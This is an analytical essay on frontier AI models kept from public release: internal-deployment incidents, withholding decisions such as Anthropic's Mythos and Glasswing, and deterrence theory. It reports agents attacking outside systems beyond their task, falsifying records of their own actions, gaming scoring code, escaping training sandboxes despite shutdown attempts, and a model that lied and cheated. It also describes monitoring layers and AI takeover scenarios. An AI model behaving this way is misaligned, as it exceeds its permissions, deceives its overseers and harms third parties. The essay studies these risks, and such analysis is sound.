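| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |
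| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its systems and contacted the FBI before it knew where the attack came from. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. So OpenAI, which in theory had the best view of its own model, did not learn what the model had done until nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

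By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down every workload using this family of models and locking down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access. The model had moved from internal deployment to storage. On 29 July staff found another version from the same family still running, which suggests that even a developer may struggle to be certain that a model is not in use.

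### What the incident is evidence for

A safety check that applied only before release would not have covered the research model behind the attack, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

The incident only partly supports the fear of losing control. Hundreds of agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them, and some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They also studied how to falsify records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody has shown that they had a lasting plan against OpenAI. Some agents refused to take part, and a few disrupted the transfer of private data.

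OpenAI's training may have encouraged the behaviour. Its researchers found that earlier agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and scoring code, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. A developer could therefore produce similar behaviour just by rewarding results without checking how the model got them, even if the model had no hidden long-term goal.

The circumstances were unusual because OpenAI had asked the agents, including the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, to attack software and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI later found that running models with the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure on this test more than 100-fold.

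OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved its monitors after studying this incident.

METR's account is independent, but its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that any omission important to its conclusions is indicated in the text.

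Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic's staff had accidentally given the models internet access, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. None of these incidents is evidence of power concentrating in a few hands or of a self-accelerating research loop.

### Anthropic's Model 2

OpenAI used its research model sparingly, but Anthropic used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios. Anthropic's 14 August risk report described the model as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then its strongest released model. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

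In the same report, Anthropic raised one of its estimates of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The estimate is for the risk that a model uses its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. For example, the model might alter the results of safety research. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, including an unreleased one.

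Anthropic revised its view because of evidence from several models, and it might have reached the same rating without training Model 2. The new rating therefore doesn't measure how dangerous Model 2 is. The size of the change is also unclear from the two labels, since "low" could mean twice the earlier risk or ten times as much.

Anthropic's loss of confidence in its tests may matter more. The company wrote that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once new models can do nearly all of a test, it no longer shows how much they have improved. If one model solves 97 of 100 tasks and the next solves 98, the second may be slightly or vastly better. Anthropic then has to rely more on the impressions of its employees, who are using the model to do their own jobs.

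In an earlier risk report, from February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. An outside review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, even though Anthropic had given METR extra non-public material. METR was reviewing a different estimate and an older model, so its criticism doesn't show that the August rating is wrong, but it suggests that Anthropic's ratings are judgements that reasonable experts may dispute.

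Heavy use of Model 2 has so far produced no publicly known disaster, which is mild evidence that a company can use such a model safely for ordinary work. But sabotage of research could stay hidden much longer than a break-in, because there may be no victim outside the company to notice it.

### OpenAI's pause and its new rules

OpenAI first paused some reinforcement learning in August to strengthen its research systems. But on 20 September an agent in a training run got past the new internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough.

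Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown. In August OpenAI had told staff who received the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that category, staff also failed to stop the model in time.

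OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. The pause also covered any use of those models with tools. This interrupted much of the internal deployment that could cause direct harm, because a model without tools can answer questions but can't act on other systems by itself.

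The pause ended on 1 October. Three days earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should need a safety case to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured document that argues, with evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. Airlines and nuclear operators use them, and OpenAI concedes that making them as rigorous for AI will be hard. The September incident shows one reason. OpenAI's own safety case had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

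Frontier training now takes place offline. OpenAI has used its strongest models to attack the new training environment, and they found further ways to escape virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks. It is much better to find such flaws in a deliberate test than in an accident, but the company can't know how many remain.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out different safeguards for three stages.

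| Stage | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without live internet access |
| Internal deployment | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| External deployment | Protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale |

A model now needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The first review fills a gap left by safety rules that apply only when a model leaves the company. It would not have prevented the July attack, because that happened during research. Someone has to run a model to find out what it can do before reviewers can approve it for staff, so isolation during testing must work before any review can help.

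OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. In September, if someone had given the order as soon as the monitor flagged the breach, this would have cut the total time from almost three hours to about 16 minutes. It would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI took days to realise that it needed to stop anything.

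Detection has therefore become the more important part of the system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for internal use. Probes read signals from inside the model, other models review its behaviour and investigate suspicious cases, and people respond to the results. OpenAI puts the compute overhead at 20% (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*), and a company in a close race will feel pressure to set aside less.

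### Comparing internal and public use

The expected harm from a model depends on how many instances run, how likely each is to cause a serious incident and how bad such an incident would be. An instance used internally could be riskier than one used by the public, but public use could still do more harm in total because the public runs many more instances.

OpenAI's ExploitGym experiment gives some idea of how much safeguards affect the second factor. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 instances internally and the public runs 10 million. The table shows how much worse the average internal incident would have to be for both groups to cause the same total harm. The instance counts are invented, and only the 100-fold ratio comes from an experiment.

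| Chance of an incident per internal instance, relative to a public one | How much worse an internal incident must be |
|---|---|
| The same | 1,000 times |
| 10 times higher | 100 times |
| 100 times higher | 10 times |

An internal incident could easily be ten times worse if the agent had access to the next model's training, because a flaw introduced there might affect every later user. It is less plausible for most incidents to be a thousand times worse. So if a developer gives its internal agents the same safeguards as its public ones, internal use would probably do less total harm in this example. But the 100-fold ratio comes from one extreme test, and the difference may be much smaller in ordinary office work.

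Some members of the public will also deliberately misuse a model, a danger the table leaves out. Internal users are fewer, and the company knows who they are. Comparing internal use with public use doesn't show whether withholding a model from the public reduces the total risk, because a developer that releases a model usually keeps using it internally too.

The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, but the July agents did not act independently. If each of 10,000 isolated agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. If that agent can tell the others, many more may follow. Copies that share a developer's network may have more opportunity to share this information than copies working for separate customers. Separating internal agents from one another therefore reduces risk more than a single agent's chance of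 failure suggests.

Internal use can also protect the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited staff use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. If it had released the model immediately, customers would have discovered the same failures. This benefit is greatest when a few people use the model under close supervision, and it shrinks if the company has already given the model broad access to its systems.

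Developers could start to provide better evidence by publishing the number of serious incidents per million tasks for internal and public use, counted by the same monitors and sorted by what the agents had permission to do. At present, outsiders mostly learn about incidents without learning how many instances ran safely. The July attack is a partial exception, because METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, so the 700 that joined the attack were at most about 3.5 per cent of them. That rate can't be assumed to hold when staff use a model to write ordinary code.

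A developer could learn more from a controlled comparison, giving the same model the same tasks under its research, internal and public safeguards. This would separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes monitoring of internal use and simulated deployment among its methods. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company invited outside groups to work inside it. These groups could check whether the comparison was fair.

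The harm per incident will be the hardest to estimate. Investigators can count the compromised servers after a break-in, but a model that subtly spoiled a safety experiment might leave no sign until a later model misbehaved. A developer could measure how often staff would miss such damage by planting known errors in its agents' research and counting how many the reviewers found.

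## Whether withholding public release lowers the total risk

A developer that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it, so the risks of theft and internal use remain. But withholding keeps the model away from members of the public who would misuse it and gives defenders time to prepare. That time matters most when the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help criminals exploit them or help the software's owner repair them first.

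The protection lasts only until someone else offers a similar model, so its value depends on how much defenders repair before then.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic began using a first version internally on 24 February 2026. On 7 April it announced a limited release to more than 40 organisations, which would look for flaws in their own code and in open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* lists eleven of them as participants in a new initiative, Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

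Anthropic was worried because the model could find security flaws and write programs to exploit them. In tests, it reproduced a flaw and built a demonstration attack on the first attempt in 83.1 per cent of cases. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, expected other companies to release similar models within six to 18 months. The restriction had support outside the company, including from the software developer Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*. Anthropic may have given up less than it seems by restricting the model, since Graham said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

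Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla used Mythos, the withheld model, to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model. This is good evidence for withholding, because Mozilla could fix the flaws before a public release let attackers use Mythos to look for them.

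Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects went less smoothly. The figures below cover flaws that the model or a human reviewer rated high or critical.

| Stage on 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model reported | 6,202 |
| Reports that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked reports that were genuine | 1,587 |
| Checked reports that were genuine and as serious as claimed | 1,094 |
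| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers, some of them unchecked | 530 |
| Flaws patched | 75 |

Open-source software maintainers are often volunteers. Several told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic expected many more patches because it was still early in the 90 days it normally allows for repairs.

Few of those patches have appeared in Anthropic's public ledger. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found that by 2 November Anthropic had claimed 37,966 findings of all severities, published 7,349 of them in the ledger and marked 217 as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since early September but only 15 new fixes. The breakdown in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security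 Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) leaves 4,866 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. At 15 fixes every eight weeks, clearing them would take about 50 years.

The true rate must be higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits whatever companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. Garrity traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. But the reports vary in quality. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, assessed 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

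Garrity also doubts that the flaws were as dangerous as Anthropic suggested, because attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. But that number could instead be low because users installed the fixes in time.

Withholding Mythos therefore seems to have helped volunteers much less than organisations that could repair their own code quickly. Anthropic also reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Many defenders may need more people to make and install repairs, which a longer delay would not give them.

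Anthropic widened access in steps. It extended Glasswing to more partners in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Newer versions of Mythos followed, along with Claude Fable, which the public can use. In October, the company merged Glasswing and a separate programme for security professionals into three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

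### The argument against delaying release alone

Around late June 2026, while Mythos Preview was still in limited release, the AI Futures Project published *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note arguing that such delays might do more harm than good. The nonprofit also wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI development ends in disaster. The note raises concerns about the internal–public gap, the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use.

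The author argues that the safety of later, more powerful models depends largely on what happens during internal AI research, and that delaying release does not delay this research. Release also helps more people understand frontier AI and prevents a few from having it to themselves. The author tentatively recommends that developers not delay release unless they also slow development and internal use.

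In July the same group proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so its argument here is not a call for faster progress.

### Why internal research may be decisive

The author worries mainly about a takeover, either by an AI system with goals of its own or by a small group that controls one. The takeover might happen only after public release, but an earlier model that did research inside the company would already have shaped the system's goals. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, that doesn't share human goals. Company and government leaders defer to Agent-5 by December, so a safety test before a later public release would come too late.

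A scenario can show how this might happen but not how likely it is. This one assumes that a model can have lasting goals and pass them to its successor without the staff noticing. Investigators found no such lasting plan in the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The author also thinks that models at the level of Mythos pose little catastrophic risk, so the argument is mainly about future models that can do most AI research themselves.

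A developer could hope to avoid disaster by refusing to release a dangerous model for as long as necessary. The author accepts that an AI system would need to be more capable to take over from inside a company than after a public release, which is a reason to withhold it, but doubts that anyone could keep refusing. The model might seem safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release. Competitors might put the company under pressure to sell it, and the weights might escape or be stolen.

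### Whether a delay slows research

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily while the public had no access, which fits the claim that delaying release does not delay internal research. A delay may even speed research up, because chips that would have served customers can be used for experiments instead. But a company that sells less has less money for new chips, so a very long delay could slow its research.

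The author accepts that delaying release might be a useful step towards delaying development. Once managers, employees and governments have accepted that a model can be too dangerous to sell, they may find it easier to accept that the next one is too dangerous to build. The author asks people who support delays for this reason to admit that it is their reason, at least to themselves.

There is little evidence either way. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August. The pause came after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, so it doesn't show that withholding a model leads to slower development. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* notes that Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain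 capabilities, but weakened this language in February. Anthropic restricted Mythos less than two months later, so at least in that case, more caution about release came with a weaker commitment to pause development.

A delay could also make further action less likely. If people hear that a company has withheld a dangerous model, they may assume the danger is over and lose interest in what the company does with the model.

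### What people learn from a public release

Gradual release predates the current dispute. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version, so that people could look for misuse before the largest came out. One argument for gradual release is that tests before release miss problems. The European think tank CFG gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users and tried to seduce them after its launch. CFG also notes that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day, although OpenAI had tested it thoroughly.

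A developer's staff can't try everything the public will. A speaker in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* estimates that about a billion people use general-purpose AI systems, in many languages that may have no fluent speakers on the internal testing team.

Release also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Anthropic published a great deal about Mythos Preview, including a 244-page description. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, calls publishing that description an unusual step for a model the company did not intend to release. Yet seven months after the launch, Garrity was still trying to work out from public records whether the claims were overhyped. Security researchers with access to the model could have tested many of them directly.

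Developers can provide some of this understanding without a release. OpenAI has invited Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work inside the company, and these outside groups may learn more about a model's internal use than any customer could. The AI Futures note argues that limited access still misses most of the benefit, because the wider public would not see what AI can do. That seems right about public awareness but less so about technical safety, where a few specialists with deep access may contribute more than millions of casual users.

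Limited access does little to spread power. Glasswing's named partners included several of the world's richest companies, which got a tool their smaller competitors could not buy. Anthropic had a defensible reason for choosing them, since flaws in their products affect billions of people. But if developers gave the same few partners early access to every new model, those partners would keep their advantage.

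The AI Futures Project has also warned against secretly training artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Secrecy is worse than withholding alone, because governments and rivals can't prepare for a model they don't know about. Stix and colleagues have the same concern about a company that gains power unnoticed. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but announced it, which gave even organisations without access a reason to improve their defences.

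### Misuse and faster rivals

The author concedes more to the case for withholding release on misuse than on other risks. Delaying the release of the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk in the short term. The effect over roughly one to five years is less clear, because the public would have less experience with the risks and fewer defenders would have the models. The author thinks delay is probably harmful in the long term, because the worst dangers may come from technologies that superintelligent AI invents. Society's best protection against those dangers would be to have managed the arrival of such AI well.

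The long-term part of this argument is the most speculative. When a government decides whether people should have a model that can help design a pathogen, it can't give much weight to how the decision might affect what a future superintelligence invents.

The balance also differs between cybersecurity and biology. Early access to a model helps defenders more in cybersecurity, because they can repair software in days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes months. Yet the author points out that a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous biological requests without hurting defenders much, whereas a refusal to look for software flaws stops defenders as well as attackers. A developer may therefore be able to release a model while withholding its biological abilities. This works only if the refusals are hard to get around, and in May Anthropic said that no company had strong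 enough safeguards for models like Mythos.

The author thinks the biggest downside of release is plausibly that it speeds up rivals' research. Other developers can use a public model to automate their own research or train their models on its answers. Dangerous capabilities then arrive sooner, and the leading developer has less of a head start, which leaves a cautious leader less time for safety work. The author guesses that the benefits of release are still larger, and suggests blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do. But such a block could also stop independent safety researchers, whose work is one of the benefits of release.

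For models that can do nearly all AI research, the author would go further and have companies release them before using them for that research. Five months later, Patel proposed a 90-day wait that follows the same order. The public would then get new models before anyone had seen how they behaved in long use by staff, although the developer could still let staff use them for less sensitive work first.

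### When a large gap closes at once

A developer that withholds its models for a long time also risks a sudden jump in what the public can do. Suppose its best internal model becomes twice as capable, on some measure, every four months. If the developer releases nothing for a year and then offers its latest model, the public sees an eightfold increase in one day, rather than a doubling every four months as each model is finished. Schools, employers, police forces and software companies would have to adapt to three doublings at once.

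A large gap between internal and public models doesn't by itself produce a jump in what the public sees. A developer could release every model exactly a year late, and the public would still see only one doubling at a time. The AI Futures note concedes that a strategy like this might be the best protection against misuse in the near to medium term, because defenders would always have models well ahead of those available to attackers.

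But the developer would need to withhold its models for years at great commercial cost, and others could still close the gap between those models and public ones. A thief could publish the weights, or a rival could release an equally strong model. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best public models by a few months, so the public would probably get much of the missing capability from someone else within a year. A developer can make that arrival less of a shock by announcing what its withheld models can do, but rivals would then also learn what is possible.

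### GPT-6.1 Astra and the pressure to sell

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that cancelling a launch may change little inside a company. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra early that month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, a week before the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI found it less honest and less careful about asking permission.

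These faults would also matter to OpenAI's own staff. An engineer who asks an agent to run a safety experiment needs a truthful account of what it did, just as a customer does. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, seemed to accept this. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports Jain's view that development must be safe inside the company as well as after release.

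*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI would instead work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. The cancellation therefore protected customers from one unreliable model without committing the company to slower development. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that OpenAI's pause in training was also under way at the time. For a few days the company was in effect delaying both release and development, as the AI Futures note recommends, though it had made the two decisions for different reasons.

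Cancelling a launch is expensive, and both companies had extra reason to sell. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes them trying to reassure governments about safety while persuading future shareholders that their businesses were growing. At the start of September, Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos after customers complained that the models refused too many legitimate requests. The company said its safeguards would intervene 85 per cent less often on medical and biological questions. If most of the earlier interventions were false alarms, the update makes the models more useful with little added risk, but the figure alone doesn't show how many dangerous requests now get through.

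That month, OpenAI released the original Astra but at first limited its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. With a limited release like this, the public can learn about most of a model's abilities while the developer withholds the most dangerous one.

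Commercial pressure can push a company to release a model too early, but it also keeps the gap small between the models a company uses internally and those it has released. That pressure would weaken if a model became worth more to the company for internal research than as a product.

### Comparing three policies

A developer with a finished model can release it at once, delay only the release, or delay both release and internal use. The example below assumes that a delay lasts six months and that the developer needs six months of work with the finished model to build its successor. It also assumes that a rival is three months behind, releases its equivalent model as soon as it is ready, and takes just as long to build its own successor.

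| Event | Release at once | Delay release only | Delay both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer starts using the model for research | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| Public gets the developer's model | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Public gets the rival's equivalent | Month 3 | Month 3 | Month 3 |
| Developer finishes the successor | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
| Rival finishes its successor | Month 9 | Month 9 | Month 9 |

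Both kinds of delay protect the public from misuse for only three months, because the rival then releases its own model. If the developer releases its model immediately, the rival could also learn from it and finish earlier than the table assumes.

If the developer delays only the public release, it has already built the successor by the time the public gets the first model. If it also delays using the model for research, it gains six months for safety work before it relies on the model, but the rival finishes a successor first.

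| Risk | Release at once | Delay release only | Delay both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the public | Highest at first, though all defenders have the model too | Lower until a rival releases an equivalent | The same as delaying release only |
| Loss of control | Research continues, and more outsiders can find faults, but rivals speed up | Research continues with fewer outsiders to find faults | Lowest if the developer uses the time for safety work and rivals also wait |
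| Concentration of power | Lowest | Highest, because only the developer and any partners can use the model | Low while nobody uses the model, unless a careless rival takes the lead |

Which policy is safest depends on how large each risk is to begin with. As a made-up example, suppose delaying only the release lowers the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent but makes a takeover somewhat more likely. If both catastrophes would be equally bad, the delay raises the total risk if it adds more than half a percentage point to the chance of a takeover.

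| Chance of a takeover without the delay | Relative increase that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 50% |

Someone who thinks a takeover is fairly likely would reject the delay if they believed it made a takeover even slightly more likely, while someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely would need to believe the delay made it 50% more likely. This may explain why sensible people disagree about Mythos even when they agree on what it can do. Nobody has measured how much a delay changes the chance of a takeover, and a delay might even lower it, because release also speeds up rivals.

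For a model like Mythos Preview, whose main known danger is hacking, a short delay in release looks reasonable if defenders use the time to fix security flaws. Once a model can do most AI research by itself, delaying only its release is much harder to defend, since the most dangerous use would continue out of public view. Delaying internal use as well would be safer if all the leading developers did it, but a developer that did so alone would, in the example, fall three months behind its rival.

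## Whether held capability invites racing, coercion or attack

A company that falls three months behind a rival mostly loses customers, but a government that thinks its country is falling behind may fear for its security. It could respond to a rival's unreleased model by racing to match it, threatening the model's owner or trying to disable the model. The theory in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* helps to judge when a held capability would protect its owner and when it would provoke others, although the evidence for the theory comes from nuclear plants.

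### What the holder of an unreleased model could threaten

In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build a weapon that it would otherwise do without. A government could similarly threaten to put an unreleased model to military use if a rival did so first, and a company could threaten to release its model if a competitor released one. The company's threat would probably fail. Releasing a finished model usually earns money, so competitors would believe the threat but expect the company to release its model eventually even if they withheld theirs, which leaves them little to gain by holding back. With nuclear weapons, the threat to build is often harder to believe than the promise not to, because building a bomb costs so much.

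Deterrence by delayed attack looks stronger for AI than for nuclear technology. A latent nuclear state needs months to build a bomb, while the holder of a finished model can load it in minutes or hours and might use it to break into an attacker's power grid. The holder would still need time to find a way into the grid and to move enough chips from commercial work. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, proposes measuring how long a government would need to redirect computing power in an emergency.

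Deterrence by doubt works by making rivals fear the worst. Unreleased models also suit this kind of deterrence, because outsiders rarely know how good a company's best internal model is. But Fuhrmann expects it to be the kind most likely to provoke an attack, because of the fear it relies on.

### Whether rivals can see the capability

One of Fuhrmann's conditions for deterrence is that rivals know about the capability. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of an unreleased version of Claude, shows how a company can display a capability without releasing it. Mathematicians can check the proof without using the model, and a company with a weak model couldn't fake a valid one.

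The proof is less useful to a foreign government trying to judge a threat. It doesn't show how much of the work the mathematician did, or whether the model is equally good at breaking into computers. Pruet and colleagues describe "spiky AI" that is extraordinary in a few narrow areas and ordinary elsewhere. The proof also reveals capability without showing whether Anthropic is holding back from further development.

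OpenAI and Anthropic's discovery of weaknesses in internet cryptography is a more worrying display of capability. Because the companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, a foreign government can't rule out that American intelligence agencies will use them to read its messages. Pruet and colleagues list advances in codebreaking among the discoveries that could cause misperception and escalation between states. Even if the companies meant no threat, a rival has to plan for what the US government might do.

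Many discoveries would give no such warning. Pruet and colleagues think advances made inside a small data centre might be essentially impossible for an adversary to see. Nuclear tests are much easier to detect. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles after the first Soviet test in 1949. Even then, some senior American officials doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. According to the essay, a country's first run of a superintelligent AI is unlikely to give an equally clear signal.

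### Whether a holder can show restraint

A developer that keeps a model off the market but uses it to build a better one isn't showing restraint in Fuhrmann's sense. Foreign governments that worry about AI research would not be very reassured that customers can't buy the model. They would be more reassured if the developer limited its own research, but they would need some way to verify those limits.

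Volpe doubts that a state close to a bomb can reassure others, and this doubt applies strongly to a developer with a finished model, which is even closer to a usable capability. AI companies would also find it harder to send the signals of restraint that Fuhrmann recommends. They have no treaty like the NPT to join, and they can't easily give up the purely military part of their work, because the training that makes a model better at finding software flaws also makes it more useful to programmers.

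One company's restraint may also achieve little while others continue. Fuhrmann gives the example of North Korea, which was probably more worried about the United States than about South Korea when it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. South Korean promises to remain non-nuclear therefore had little effect. Similarly, if OpenAI stopped training new models, the Chinese government would still have Anthropic and Google to worry about.

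### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Private companies hold the strongest AI models, and a company can't sign a treaty or promise that its government won't take over a model in a war. A foreign government may therefore treat a company's model as a national asset even if the company has no military plans. The US government might also promise restraint without knowing everything its companies are doing.

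A finished model is hard to destroy because its weights are easy to copy. Bombing a data centre would reduce the number of instances the owner can run, but may leave copies of the weights intact elsewhere. An attacker could instead steal the weights and gain the same capability. A rival that wants to stop a model from existing at all has to act before training finishes, which gives it a reason to attack early.

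A lead in AI also fades much faster than a stock of enriched uranium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes an argument that espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. A rival that expects to catch up in six months has less reason to risk a war, but the holder of the model has more reason to use it while the lead lasts, perhaps to help develop a successor.

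Finally, unlike a stockpile of enriched uranium, a held model can act without orders, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese ministry in the same way, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or an operation by the US government.

### Why a rival might strike early

Critics of latent nuclear deterrence worry most about two rivals that can each build nuclear weapons quickly. Kenneth Waltz, a leading international relations theorist, expected such states to rush to build bombs in a crisis so that no one else could gain an advantage by being first. AI could create the same fear of a rival moving first if a small lead might become decisive.

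Pruet and colleagues compare gradual and abrupt AI progress. If AI improves gradually, a country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. But if it improves abruptly, that country may expect to suffer more under a dominant rival than in a war now. A country that believes it will have time to respond is less likely to attack, whether or not it is right.

A simplified calculation shows how the weaker country's decision to attack depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to become dominant. Suppose it would lose 100 units of value if the rival became dominant, and an attack has a 50 per cent chance of preventing this. Attacking is worthwhile if 50 units, multiplied by the chance of dominance, exceeds what the country would lose by attacking. If it would lose 5 units through covert sabotage, it would attack once it thought the chance of dominance was above 10 per cent. If it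 would lose 40 units through a missile strike, the chance would have to be above 80 per cent. Secrecy could therefore provoke sabotage long before it provoked open war, because a government that can't see a rival's progress may easily put the chance above 10 per cent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to explain why deterrence might fail in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds V*:

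V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here I is the up-front loss from acting, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can retaliate. With I at 1 and D at 100, the prize must be worth about 12 to justify a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success, but 910 to justify one with a 10 per cent chance. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make a first strike very unattractive.

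The paper assumes that a country that loses the race to AGI has no such second strike, because the winner dominates it in every field. Waiting is also dangerous, because the loser would suffer the disaster too if the winner lost control of its AI. Both countries therefore have a reason to race.

The assumption of complete dominance may be too strong. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines could still retaliate unless its rival's AI found a way to locate them. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could prevent even a superintelligence from finding the submarines. But they add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to act in a crisis. People can count missiles but not AI capability, so two governments might also go to war because each believed it was ahead.

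The current extent of this race is open to dispute. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn that American attempts to win could provoke the race that Americans fear.

### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

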